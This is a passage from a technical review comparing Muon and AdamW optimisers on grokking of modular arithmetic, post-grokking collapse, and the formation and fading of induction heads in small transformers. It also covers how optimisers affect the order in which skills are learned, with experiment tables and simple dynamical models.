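| Orthogonalisation only, one iteration | 4,875 / 4,875 | 1,512 / 5,438 | 662 / 7,600 |

The one-iteration version of Muon always crossed the threshold first. It also became stable first at the lowest learning rate, but full Muon became stable sooner than it did at the two higher rates. At η = 0.003, full Muon no longer crossed the threshold before AdamW, but it became stable 15–28% sooner than AdamW at all three rates.

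Full Muon looks less stable in the sweep than in the earlier five-seed ablation. At η = 0.001, its stable time was 4,744 steps in the sweep and 1,856 in the ablation. The sweep probably used longer runs, since some of its stable times are well above 7,000 steps and none in the ablation reaches 5,000. If so, Muon's networks lost accuracy only after the step at which the ablation runs ended.

*Second-Order Muon Done Right* reports a more extreme case, comparing Muon with Go-MUON, a variant that also uses information about the curvature of the loss. The paper defines grokking as the first of five consecutive evaluations with at least 99% test accuracy. On addition modulo 107, Go-MUON reached this point at step 220 and Muon at step 4,520, a twentyfold difference. But the Go-MUON network later fell below 99% and recovered for the last time at step 4,480, so it had almost no advantage in stable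 time. On addition modulo 103, the steps were 290 and 2,320. Each result comes from a single seed.

### A wider sweep, and collapse after grokking

*Post-Grokking Collapse* reports the most thorough comparison, in which one-layer transformers trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 for 100,000 steps. The comparison covered 11 combinations of η and λ for AdamW and nine for Muon's hidden matrices, with one seed each. The models grokked in all nine Muon settings but in only seven of the 11 AdamW settings.

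They then ran one setting per optimiser with five seeds. The median grokking time was 5,400 steps for Muon and 8,300 for AdamW. Muon was also much more consistent, with all five runs between 5,300 and 5,400 steps, while AdamW's ranged from 4,000 to 11,700.

The advantage was larger in some other set-ups, each tested with one run per optimiser. A two-layer network grokked at step 2,300 with Muon and step 5,100 with AdamW. A four-layer network grokked at step 52,600 with Muon and had not grokked after 300,000 steps with AdamW. A Muon step took 1.75 to 1.8 times as long as an AdamW step in these deeper networks, so in elapsed time the two-layer network grokked only 1.28 times as fast with Muon as with AdamW.

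The sweep also suggests that weight decay affects the delay differently under Muon. For AdamW at η = 0.001, raising λ from 1 to 3 reduced the grokking time from 52,500 steps to 8,200. For Muon, an intermediate λ of 0.1 was fastest at every learning rate. At η = 0.01, the network took 19,500 steps to grok with λ = 0.03, 6,000 with λ = 0.1 and 8,500 with λ = 0.3, so the inverse relation between λ and the delay doesn't hold across this range. The λ values for Muon apply only to the hidden matrices, because AdamW decayed the embeddings and readout with λ = 1 throughout.

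Muon grokked sooner than AdamW, but its test accuracy was much less stable afterwards. Accuracy later dropped below 95% in all nine Muon settings and in four of the seven AdamW settings that had grokked. Under AdamW, drops were more frequent at higher learning rates, with none at η = 0.001 or below and up to 918 evaluations below 95% at η = 0.01. In the five-seed comparison, every Muon run had between 137 and 321 such evaluations, while four of the five AdamW runs had one or two.

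### Where the collapse begins

For five of these collapses, the experimenters saved the network immediately before and after the damaging step, then swapped the readouts between the two copies. Test accuracy was 91–100% with the new features and the old readout, but only 1–67% with the old features and the new readout. The damage therefore came from the readout, which AdamW trains even in a "Muon" run.

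The features just before the readout had developed an enormous average value, μ, shared by all inputs. Let h be the features for one input and ΔW the change in the readout. The resulting change in the logits is

$$\Delta z = \Delta W\,(h-\mu) + \Delta W\,\mu$$

The second term is the same for every input. In these networks μ has length 10,000, so if the readout weights for one answer move by 0.001 in the direction of μ, the logit of that answer rises by 10 for every input. The network may then give that answer for every input. Applying only the second term reproduced the accuracy after each collapse to within 0.33 percentage points.

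The collapsed networks still contained the information needed to solve the task. A new readout, fitted to their features using only training examples, reached 98–100% accuracy on the held-out examples.

The growth of μ appears to come from the same rounding error that causes slingshots. The experimenters tested this by continuing the five runs from step 6,000, after grokking, with different changes. They counted a collapse when training and test accuracy were both below 90%:

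| Change from step 6,000 | Runs that collapsed by step 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 |
| Muon's learning rate cut from 0.03 to 0.003 | 5 of 5 |
| Loss calculated accurately | 0 of 5 |

This is strong evidence that rounding errors contribute to the collapse. Correcting the gradient only at the damaging step did not help, so the problem builds up beforehand. Cutting Muon's learning rate also weakened its weight decay, which makes that test harder to interpret.

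Rounding errors can't explain every collapse, though. When the experimenters normalised the features and calculated the loss accurately from the start, all four new runs still collapsed after grokking. In these networks, updates to the embeddings, which AdamW also trains, caused the collapse.

Muon may still contribute indirectly. Because it replaces all the singular values, its steps stay about the same size even when the gradient almost vanishes. Before one collapse, the hidden gradient grew nearly fourfold while Muon's step barely changed. Freezing either the hidden matrices or the readout prevented this collapse for the 2,000 steps tested, so it occurs only when both are being updated. Freezing the embeddings and readout soon after grokking kept accuracy above 95% on all five seeds, without slowing grokking.

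### Do the two optimisers learn the same mechanism?

Wang found that Muon, unlike AdamW, spreads the embedding almost evenly over all frequencies. This might just mean that Muon had left the random initial embedding in place. Wang rejected this explanation after measuring the embedding's change from initialisation, which was about as large as the initial embedding under both optimisers. This check is not conclusive, because an embedding that weight decay shrinks almost to zero also changes by about its initial size, and what remains can keep the flat spectrum of random weights.

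*Post-Grokking Collapse* gives better evidence because it examines the features just before the readout for all 12,769 input pairs. It splits these features into waves over the two inputs and calculates the effective number of waves, which equals n when n waves share the power equally. In matched runs, this number averaged about 5 for AdamW and 326 for Muon, and the contrast was similar over five seeds. Removing orthogonalisation and the division that precedes it reduced Muon's figure to about 4, so orthogonalisation probably causes the power to spread over more waves.

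For AdamW, 91% of the power was in waves that depend only on a + b, the kind that the rotation mechanism uses for its output. For Muon, the share was 28%. Keeping just these waves, plus the constant part, gave 100% accuracy in both cases. This doesn't show that the two networks share a mechanism, because the filter averages the features over all inputs with the same answer. Each answer has 113 input pairs, of which about 34 are in the training set, so even a lookup table that contained only the training pairs would reach 100% accuracy after this averaging.

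The two optimisers clearly produce different representations but may still produce the same algorithm, since a network could run the rotation mechanism on a few frequencies or on many. Schiffman's AdamW networks, for example, ended up using nearly all available frequencies under strong weight decay. Finding out whether the algorithms differ would require tracing the computation through the attention and MLP layers, as Nanda and colleagues did for AdamW.

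### Why equal steps might help

In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) argue that grokking is slow because the gradient is much stronger in some directions than in others. They illustrate this with a linear model that has one strong and one weak feature. The strong feature is enough to fit the training data, but fitting the test data also requires the right weight on the weak one. If the weak feature has variance ε, gradient descent shrinks the error in its weight by a factor of 1 − ηε per step. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, reducing the error by a factor of e takes about 1,000 steps. If all directions move at the same speed, it takes about 10 steps.

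Their method sets all singular values of the gradient to the same size, much as Muon does with the momentum. On modular addition and multiplication, networks trained this way grokked within a few epochs, long before those trained with SGD. They found that the gradient of a small network was very uneven throughout training on addition modulo 97. These results support the argument, but SGD is a weak baseline because AdamW already corrects part of the imbalance. Equalising learning speeds could also change the order in which a network learns several skills.

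A constant step size may also help. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using orthogonalised updates of fixed length, without momentum, for the hidden weights. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8% in each of 20 runs, yet held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90% and the hidden features became more suited to addition. These updates can therefore keep improving a network while its training loss is almost flat, though the experiment doesn't show that they do so faster than AdamW.

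### Grokfast: amplifying slow gradients

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, also strengthen weak parts of the gradient, but they look for parts that persist over time. They suggest that the rapidly changing part of the gradient leads to memorisation and the slowly changing part to generalisation. Grokfast adds an average of recent gradients to the current one before passing it to the optimiser:

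$$\hat g_t = g_t + K\,\bar g_t$$

Here $\bar g_t$ is the average and K sets how strongly to amplify it. With K = 5, a constant gradient becomes six times as large, while one that changes sign at every step stays almost the same. Adam already averages gradients, but typically over about ten steps, whereas Grokfast worked best with an average over 100 steps.

Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97 with Adam and η = 0.001. They measured the number of steps to 95% held-out accuracy:

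| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Adam | 39,890 |
| Grokfast | 2,940 |
| Grokfast, starting after memorisation | 1,920 |
| Grokfast with weight decay of 0.01 | 790 |
| Slow part only, starting after memorisation | Did not converge |

The reported 50-fold speed-up combines two changes. Grokfast alone gave a 13.6-fold speed-up, and adding weight decay gave a further 3.7-fold. The same weight decay without Grokfast made training unstable, so the two seem to work well together. However, Lee and colleagues say they used Adam for this task, so the weight decay may have been an L2 penalty.

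The last method failed, which shows that the fast part of the gradient is also necessary. This weakens the idea that the fast part only helps the network memorise.

### How well tuned were the baselines?

The speed-ups are largest where the baseline had the least tuning. Lee and colleagues searched 28 combinations of K and averaging length but kept Adam's learning rate fixed. Their baseline also seems to have had no weight decay, although adding it is often the most effective way to shorten the delay. In Wang's experiments, AdamW reached the same accuracy on the same operation in 2,250 steps, fewer than Grokfast needed without decay. The networks differ, so this comparison is rough, but a well-tuned AdamW baseline would probably remove much of the 50-fold gain.

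Wang tested both optimisers at the same three learning rates, but the same η typically produces smaller weight updates with Muon than with AdamW. The entries of an orthogonal 128 × 128 matrix are typically about 0.09, so Muon moves each weight by around 0.09η, while AdamW can move it by almost η. *Post-Grokking Collapse* selected a learning rate 30 times as high for Muon's hidden matrices as for AdamW. In Wang's sweep, first-crossing times were still falling at the highest learning rate for both optimisers, so neither was at its fastest.

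The Go-MUON comparison used only two learning rates per optimiser and one seed, which is too little to support claims of eightfold or twentyfold gains.

*Post-Grokking Collapse* has the best-tuned baseline, but it selected settings differently for the two optimisers. The experimenters chose the fastest AdamW setting that never dropped below 95% in the sweep. No Muon setting met that condition, so they chose the fastest one regardless. If the fastest setting is used for both, Muon takes 5,400 steps and AdamW takes 6,300, which reduces Muon's lead from 1.5 times to 1.2 times. That comparison favours AdamW too much, because its fastest setting failed to grok reliably on three of five seeds.

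AdamW might also have done better with more tuning, because the selected λ = 3 was the highest value in the sweep and grokking time was still falling steeply as λ rose. A one-layer network therefore probably groks modular addition in somewhat fewer steps with Muon than with well-tuned AdamW, and the difference is probably less than a factor of two.

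## Induction heads in small transformers trained on synthetic tasks

An induction head has three parts: the previous-token record, the matching and the copying. Improving one part hardly lowers the loss until the others work, so its gradient is initially weak.

To study how induction heads form, researchers train small transformers on synthetic tasks. In the usual task, the model receives a list of items, each followed by its label, then one of the items again, and has to predict its label. If the labels change from sequence to sequence, the model can't memorise them and has to look them up in the input. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the pairing without any change to its weights.

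### Why growth starts slowly and then accelerates

Multiplying three weights is enough to produce a plateau followed by a sudden drop. Suppose a model has weights a, b and c, and training pushes their product towards 1:

$$L = \tfrac12(1-abc)^2$$

Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, a changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\, bc\,(1-abc)$$

where t counts steps. While b and c are close to zero, a hardly moves, and the same applies to the other two. If all three start at the same small value w, they stay equal and follow

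$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\, w^2(1-w^3)$$

Doubling w therefore makes it grow about four times as fast. The table shows how long each stage takes from a start of 0.01:

| Growth of each weight | Loss at the end of the stage | Steps at η = 0.01 | Steps at η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.499 | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.383 | 810 | 405 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.037 | 140 | 70 |

At a learning rate of η = 0.01, the loss stays within 0.2% of its initial value of 0.5 for 9,000 steps, then falls by over 90% of that value in the next 950. Doubling η halves the number of steps in both phases. The weights still pass through the same values, so the learning rate summed over the steps up to each stage does not change.

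The initial weights matter as much as η. Starting them at 0.005 instead of 0.01 lengthens the first stage from 9,000 to 19,000 steps. If the product had only two weights, growth would be exponential and the smaller starting value would add only 70 steps. With a single weight there is no plateau, because the weight changes fastest at the beginning.

Adam would almost remove the plateau from this example. It moves a weight by about η per step even when the gradient is small, so the three weights would climb from 0.01 to 0.9 in about 90 steps. But real gradients come from random batches, which makes them noisy. When the noise is much larger than the signal, Adam divides the gradient by the size of the noise, so growth again depends on the signal's strength. Plateaus can therefore survive under Adam, as they do in the next experiment.

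### Separating the parts of the head

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, extended the example to three vectors and looked for the corresponding parts in a real transformer. Their model had a width of 64 and two attention layers with eight heads each. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a query image of one of the two characters. There were five possible labels.

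The model soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose abruptly to 99.99% just as heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. The model also handled characters and label pairs that it had not seen in training.

To find out which parts held each other back, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They forced chosen activations to their ideal values from the first step of training and let the model learn the rest:

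- When they supplied the correct attention pattern in the second layer, the model only had to learn to copy the label to the output. The loss fell smoothly, without a plateau.
- When they supplied the previous-token record and the copying, the model only had to learn the matching. The curve was again close to smooth.
- When they supplied the previous-token record alone, a plateau remained, but the drop took less than half as long as in the full model.

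These results are good evidence that the abrupt rise comes from three parts that each develop smoothly on their own: recording the previous token, matching and copying. Earlier explanations focused on the first two.

Clamping also showed that more characters delayed the jump by slowing the matching, and more labels delayed it by slowing the copying. A different learning rate might also affect one part more than another, but Singh and colleagues trained with Adam at a constant rate of 0.00001, so their runs don't test this.

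In tests during training of the full model, copying also appeared to improve abruptly, because it improves smoothly only when the other parts are already in place. A sudden rise in the prefix-matching score therefore doesn't show that matching was the part that delayed the induction head's formation.

The number of heads also affects the timing. Each of the eight heads in the second layer could learn the task alone, but the jump came later than with all eight. The full model formed several induction heads whose effects added up, so removing any one of them at the end of training reduced accuracy by at most 1%. If a change of optimiser weakened one head, task accuracy might not show it.

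### The same jump under SGD

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) found a similar sequence in a two-layer attention network followed by a small classifier. The context contained eight items, each with one of 32 possible labels. Reddy used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and ran each experiment with six seeds. The network first learned to guess among the labels in the context, then jumped to perfect accuracy as the previous-token and matching patterns appeared together. The learning curves were very similar across seeds when aligned at 50% accuracy.

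The network doesn't need to learn to attend to labels in general before it can form an induction head, even though it does learn this during the slow phase before the jump. Reddy tested this with a reduced model in which a single number controlled each attention pattern. When Reddy fixed the number for attention to labels in general at zero, the abrupt transition still occurred.

Reddy attributes the abruptness to nested nonlinear functions. The first layer's attention scores pass through a softmax, the result affects the second layer's scores, and those pass through another softmax before they reach the classifier. Until a function has been learned, it weakens the gradient for the functions nested inside it. This cause is more specific than the simple product of three weights, but in both cases progress on one part strengthens the gradient for another.

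Abrupt learning occurred with SGD in one set-up and Adam in the other, so it does not require an adaptive optimiser. The two experiments can't show which optimiser forms heads sooner, because their tasks, networks and learning rates all differ.

### Nineteen dimensions, three of which form the head

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived mathematically when induction heads emerge. They first trained an ordinary two-layer attention network with AdamW, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, and found that its weight matrices had a simple structure. They then designed a reduced network that keeps this structure, with one head per layer, no MLPs, and separate space for each layer's output.

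The reduced network has $28D^2$ weights, where D is the length of the vector for each item. With D = 32 that is 28,672 weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that training uses only 19 directions in this space, whatever the value of D. The proof relies on symmetry:

1. The items, labels and position markers are random vectors with no preferred direction. Rotating all the items in the data therefore leaves their distribution unchanged.
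2. The average gradient over all possible data must then be unchanged too. A block of a weight matrix that meets this condition can only be a multiple of a fixed simple matrix, such as the identity.
3. The weights start at zero, which already fits this pattern, so every gradient step preserves it. One number is then enough to describe each multiple, and the three weight matrices contain 19 of them.

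The proof assumes gradient descent on the whole data distribution. Networks trained with ordinary SGD ended with the predicted structure plus some noise. Starting from zero is a common approximation to small random weights. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), which analyses transformers that learn Markov chains in context, also uses this approximation.

Only three of the 19 numbers, here called a, b and c, became large in training, and together they make up an induction head. a makes each label attend to the item before it, b makes the query attend to the label whose record matches it, and c passes that label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 numbers at zero, the head formed slightly sooner, so those numbers are not needed for the head to form.

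### Why a longer context delays the head

Muşat and colleagues proved that, with N item–label pairs in the context, c grows first, in a time proportional to N. Then b grows, followed by a, each in a time proportional to N². They proved this for the case where only these three numbers can change, the input vectors are at right angles to each other, and the query always refers to the last pair.

Their full equations are long, but become much simpler when N is large and attention is still spread almost evenly over the context:

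$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx \frac{\eta(1-c)}{N}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \approx \frac{\eta\, c\, e^{a}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} \approx b\,\frac{db}{dt}$$

An untrained attention layer averages everything in the context. The correct label is one of about 2N vectors in that average, so the output layer learns from a weak signal, proportional to 1/N. Both layers dilute the matching part's signal in this way, so that signal is proportional to 1/N². The previous-token part also depends on b, so it cannot start learning until matching has begun.

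These equations imply that c reaches one half after about 0.7N/η steps, b after about N²/η and a after about 1.7N²/η. Muşat and colleagues define the head as present once all three exceed one half, but the loss has barely begun to fall at that point. With 16 pairs, b is about 1 by then, and the correct label still receives only 3.3% of the query's attention, compared with 3.1% under uniform attention.

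The useful head forms somewhat later. As a grows, the factor $e^a$ makes b grow faster, which makes a grow faster too. In the simplified equations, both rise sharply at about 2.5N²/η steps. The equations become inaccurate just before then, but attention concentrates on the correct label at about this time, so the timing of the drop in loss also follows the quadratic law.

Doubling the number of pairs thus quadruples the wait, while doubling η halves it. To keep the wait constant when the number of pairs doubles, η would have to quadruple, provided that training remained stable. Unlike in the product of three weights, smaller initial weights do not lengthen the wait much here, because even when they start at zero, the network passes on a little of the correct label and c starts to change.

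Muşat and colleagues confirmed the quadratic law in runs restricted to the three numbers, with η = 100. Such a high rate is possible because the gradients in this small problem are weak. They used η = 1 for runs of the reduced network with all its weights. They did not compare learning rates within either experiment, so the inverse dependence on η is an untested result of assuming gradient flow. They also did not test the quadratic law with AdamW, which could weaken the dependence on N by enlarging small gradients. The law may not apply to natural text, where longer contexts usually contain more repetitions.

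### A lower learning rate that restored learning

Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, did change the learning rate directly, although in a network with a non-standard form of attention. Their method adds to each key vector a multiple of its difference from the previous one:

$$\hat k_t = k_t + \kappa\,(k_t - k_{t-1})$$

The queries change in the same way. Each key then contains some information about the previous token, which in principle lets a single layer carry out induction. The coupling κ sets how strongly the previous token contributes, and κ = 0 gives ordinary attention.

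The models had 12 layers and 91.3 million parameters, and were trained on random sequences that repeat after 192 to 288 tokens. The repeat distance varied between sequences, so copying from a fixed distance did not work. Training used AdamW with a constant learning rate of 0.0003, no warmup and up to 3,000 steps. The recorded outcome was when accuracy on held-out sequences reached 50%, which measures success at the task but does not identify the heads responsible.

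With ordinary attention, two of three runs reached 50%, after 2,500 and 2,900 steps. With κ = 0.8, all three runs reached it, after 717 steps on average. At κ = 1 and 1.2, all six runs stayed at chance, and even their training loss hardly fell.

This could have been a limit of the attention method or a sign that the learning rate was too high. The coupling can multiply attention scores by up to (1 + 2κ)², which is 9 at κ = 1, so a weight update of a given size can change the attention pattern much more. Maitra and colleagues tested the second explanation by dividing η by this factor. They also tried keeping the original η with a warmup of 200 steps. The runs at each coupling used the same initial weights and the same data as before:

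| Coupling κ | Change | Peak η | Runs that reached 50% | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 0.0003 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 1.0 | Warmup | 0.0003 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 1.0 | Lower learning rate | 0.000033 | 2 of 3 | 1,350 and 1,750 |
| 0.8 | None | 0.0003 | 3 of 3 | 600, 650 and 900 |
| 0.8 | Warmup | 0.0003 | 1 of 2 | 1,650 |
| 0.8 | Lower learning rate | 0.000044 | 1 of 2 | 1,300 |

The runs with a lower learning rate had a budget of 6,000 steps, but both successes at κ = 1 came well before step 3,000, so the longer budget doesn't explain them. The third run had not reached 50% when it ended, though its loss was still falling. With three runs per setting, the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. The loss curves strengthen the case, since all three runs at the lower rate were learning and none at the original rate were.

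A brief warmup probably failed because it ends at the same high rate. Warmup can protect a network from instability that occurs only at the start of training, but not from a rate that stays too high afterwards.

Maitra and colleagues support this explanation by measuring how strongly the attention layer amplifies small changes to its input. Of the 11 runs in this experiment, all those whose amplification rose above 30 stayed at chance, and all the others were at least making progress. At κ = 1, the lower learning rate kept peak amplification between 0.9 and 1.3, whereas with warmup the peak reached 36 to 106.

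Their earlier runs cast some doubt on the claim that the coupling causes the instability. At κ = 0.2, where the coupling can multiply the scores by only about 2, neither of two runs learned the task, and their final amplification averaged 65, close to the average of 73 at κ = 1.2. A learning rate of 0.0003 may have been near the limit of stability for this network at several couplings. The experimenters did not try a lower rate with ordinary attention, so it might have learned more slowly partly because of the learning rate they chose.

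The runs at κ = 0.8 also fit gradient flow poorly. Reducing η by a factor of 6.8 should have increased the wait from 717 steps to about 4,800, but one run took only 1,300 steps and the other had not reached 50% after 6,000. Warmup removed about 100 steps' worth of learning rate but delayed the jump at this coupling by far more. Small differences in a run can affect the timing, as one run reached 50% after 1,150 steps and a repeat with identical settings took 1,000. That variation is much smaller than the delays under warmup, and two runs per setting are too few to explain them.

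Lowering the learning rate can make a mechanism appear sooner, or appear at all, if the original rate was too high for the network to learn. Under gradient flow, lowering it only delays the mechanism. Researchers who test only one learning rate can't distinguish a slowly forming mechanism from an unstable run unless they also check the training loss.

### When in-context learning fades

A model that forms an induction head may not keep using it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that in-context learning can appear and later disappear. Its experiments used transformers trained on sequences of labelled items with a query at the end. The data were designed so that a model could answer either by copying the label from the context or by storing each item's label in its weights, which researchers call in-weights learning.

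An experimenter can test whether a model learns in context or relies on its weights by giving an item a different label in the context from the one it had in training. A model that learns in context gives the new label, while one that relies on its weights gives the old one. Test sequences with new items also work, because the weights hold no label for them.

In these experiments, in-context learning emerged first and was then replaced by in-weights learning, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets. The training loss therefore can't be used to predict the change, and a later checkpoint can be worse at in-context learning than an earlier one.

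Experiments suggest that L2 regularisation might make in-context learning last longer. They also provide initial evidence that in-context and in-weights learning compete within the network. The efficiency argument from grokking may explain why a penalty on large weights could help. Storing a separate label for every item takes more total weight than using a head that can copy any label, so the penalty should weaken in-weights learning more than in-context learning.

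The penalty has the opposite effect in the minimal model of *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024). There, an L2 penalty on the attention head makes in-context learning fade once the network has memorised the data well enough, whereas in-context learning persists without the penalty. A strong penalty also affects whether the network acquires in-context learning at all.

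These findings are compatible if the penalties act on different weights. A penalty on the whole network discourages both strategies, especially the one that needs larger weights. A penalty on the head alone does not act on the weights that store the memorised labels. Once memorisation brings the training loss close to zero, the gradient no longer counteracts the penalty, which then shrinks the head's weights.

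Under decoupled decay, the decay timescale gives an estimate of how quickly this could happen. An attention score is a product of query and key weights, so if both shrink by a factor of e in 1/(ηλ) steps, the score shrinks by the same factor in half that time. Suppose the correct position has a score of 8 and 15 others have scores of 0. The softmax gives the correct position 99.5% of the attention. Its share is still 78% when the score has fallen to 4, but only 33% at 2. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the fall from 8 to 2 takes about 6,900 steps if no gradient opposes it. A steady decline in the weights can therefore cause a fairly sudden loss of the ability.

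The training data, as well as regularisation, influences which strategy survives. In Reddy's experiments, the network always ended up with in-weights learning when some training sequences drew the query and the context items independently. The context of such a sequence usually doesn't contain the answer, so an induction head alone can't bring the training loss to zero. When the head solved every sequence, the gradient for storing labels almost vanished and in-weights learning stopped. Whether weight decay preserves or removes an induction head therefore depends on the data as well as on which weights it shrinks.

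## Whether skills are learned one at a time or together

The parts of an induction head strengthen one another, so the whole head appears quickly. When a task requires several separate skills, the optimiser can influence whether a network learns them one at a time or together. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue that gradient descent learns skills one at a time, starting with the strongest, while Muon learns them together. They also argue that learning skills together can keep a network from finding a rule that the skills share.

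### Why gradient descent pauses between skills

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the loss is ½(s − uv)², where s is a positive target. At u = v = 0 the gradient is zero. Raising both weights lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. Gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so it slows down near a saddle point and the loss curve shows a plateau.

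A two-layer linear network contains many such products. It multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, with no activation function in between. The training data define a set of components, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. A component's strength s measures how strongly the two patterns are correlated. For each component, the network has a product σ = uv, which must grow from almost zero to s.

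If u and v start equal, gradient descent with small steps gives

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma)$$

where t is the number of steps multiplied by η. While σ is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, so the time to escape the saddle point is proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithm of the starting value. Once the network has learned the strongest component, it is close to another saddle point, where all the other components are still near zero. The loss hardly falls again until the next component has grown. This preference for simple solutions early in training is a form of simplicity bias.

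For Muon, Dragutinović and colleagues analyse an idealised version, Spectral GD, which has no momentum and orthogonalises the gradient exactly. Since every direction gets a step of the same size, u and v both grow at a constant rate until their product reaches the target:

$$\sigma = \min(t^2,\, s)$$

All components follow the same curve, and each stops when it reaches its own strength, s. The time to learn a component is therefore proportional to √s, so the weakest one finishes first. There is no plateau, because the steps do not shrink when the gradient does.

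In an example with two components, s = 4 and s = 1, both start at σ = 0.0001. Under gradient descent, the strong component is 99% complete at t = 1.9, when the weak one has reached only 0.4% of its target. By then the loss has dropped from 8.5 to 0.5, and it stays there until the weak component grows enough to reduce it further. The weak component reaches 10% of its target at t = 3.5 and 99% at t = 6.9. Under idealised Muon, both components reach about 1 at t = 1, which completes the weak one and brings the strong one a quarter of the way to its target. The strong one finishes at t = 2. These times do not show which optimiser is faster, because the same η produces steps of different sizes.

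In this theory, halving a small learning rate η doubles the number of steps for every component in both cases, but the order stays the same. Changing the optimiser, however, can alter the order in which the theory predicts skills will appear.

With larger steps, idealised Muon oscillates around the correct value, because even a tiny error produces a full step. When u and v are near 1, each step changes σ by about 2η, so at η = 0.01 σ keeps jumping by about 0.02. Dragutinović and colleagues found in simulations that adding momentum did not remove these oscillations. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a two-layer network that classified handwritten digits. Muon with η = 0.1 lowered the training loss fastest at first, but after about 400 steps the loss kept oscillating and Adam with η = 0.001 overtook it.

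The proofs assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and tiny initial weights that already line up with the components. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) cites a proof that equal-rate learning also occurs in a bilinear classifier.

### Heads in linear attention

Dragutinović and colleagues derived a similar result for attention heads. Each training sequence contains input vectors x and their outputs y = w·x, where w changes from sequence to sequence. The model has to work out w from these examples and predict the output for a final x. It has one layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax. Each head's contribution is a product of three weights (key, query and value) rather than two. Under gradient descent it therefore grows like the product abc, which was used earlier to explain the plateau before an induction head forms.

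The inputs vary more in some directions than in others. From initial weights of size ε, gradient descent learns the head for a direction with variance λ after a plateau of length about 1/(λ²ε). The plateau for a variance of 1 is 16 times as long as the plateau for a variance of 4. Under idealised Muon, all heads grow at the same rate. When the context is long, each finishes in a time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$, so the head for a variance of 4 takes about 0.63 times as long as the head for a variance of 1.

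This result requires as many heads as input dimensions, with each head initially aligned to a different direction and all heads equally small. Weights that the task does not need must start at zero. The idealised update acts on matrices that combine the vectors of all heads, rather than on the weight matrices of a normal implementation. However, the heads still grew together in simulations without the alignment or with the normal matrices. With 20 heads and two input dimensions, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task required, while idealised Muon activated all of them.

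### The cycle task

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for consequences in an ordinary softmax transformer by training it on sequences that move around a circle of the numbers 1 to 8 with a fixed skip. A skip of 3, for example, gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and then 1 again. They trained the model on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested it on −2.

The transformer had two attention layers with two heads each, and no MLPs or layer normalisation. Its token vectors had eight entries, so it had at most a few thousand weights. It trained with squared loss for 40,000 steps on batches of 512. SGD used momentum of 0.9 and learning rates of 1.0 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. Muon used a learning rate of 0.0003, momentum of 0.95 and no weight decay.

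Both models learned the training skips. The SGD-trained model predicted the unseen skip of −2 almost as well as the skip of 2, while the Muon-trained model did poorly on it. The SGD-trained model relied mainly on one head, whereas the Muon-trained model used both more equally. The difference between the optimisers persisted when −1 was the unseen skip and when each layer had three or four heads. Dragutinović and colleagues do not state the number of seeds.

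They conclude that SGD found the structure common to all skips, but the test does not identify that structure. Every sequence repeats after at most eight numbers, so for any skip, a model can correctly predict every number after the first eight by copying the number from eight positions back, without using the fact that −2 is the reverse of 2. A model could also fit most of the training data by memorising which number follows each of the 40 pairs of neighbouring numbers in it, but this would not help with the eight new pairs that a skip of −2 produces. The Muon-trained model may have learned something closer to this second solution.

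Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that Muon fails because the heads it trains learn related skips separately. Separate heads cannot be the whole explanation, because Muon also failed with one head per layer, although a single head can still store the skips in different directions of its weight matrices.

SGD's success depended on details of the set-up:

| Change to the original experiment | Result on the unseen skip |
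|---|---|
| Adam or AdamW instead of SGD | Failed |
| Cross-entropy instead of squared loss | SGD and Muon both failed, and SGD's loss eventually exploded |
| Layer normalisation added | SGD and Muon both failed |
| MLPs added | SGD and Muon both failed |
| Head rank reduced from 12 to 8 or 4 | SGD struggled |
| Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 for Muon | Muon still failed |

Language models normally use cross-entropy, layer normalisation and MLPs, and any one of these was enough to remove SGD's advantage. Some of the failures might be due to poor tuning, since such changes can shift the best learning rate.

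Introducing the skips gradually did not help Muon. With AdamW, the model predicted −2 better when the heads started training one after another, and the rows of their query and key matrices one at a time, although success varied greatly with the learning rate. This supports the idea that the order in which weights develop matters, separately from the order of the data.

### Shared representations and misleading pixels

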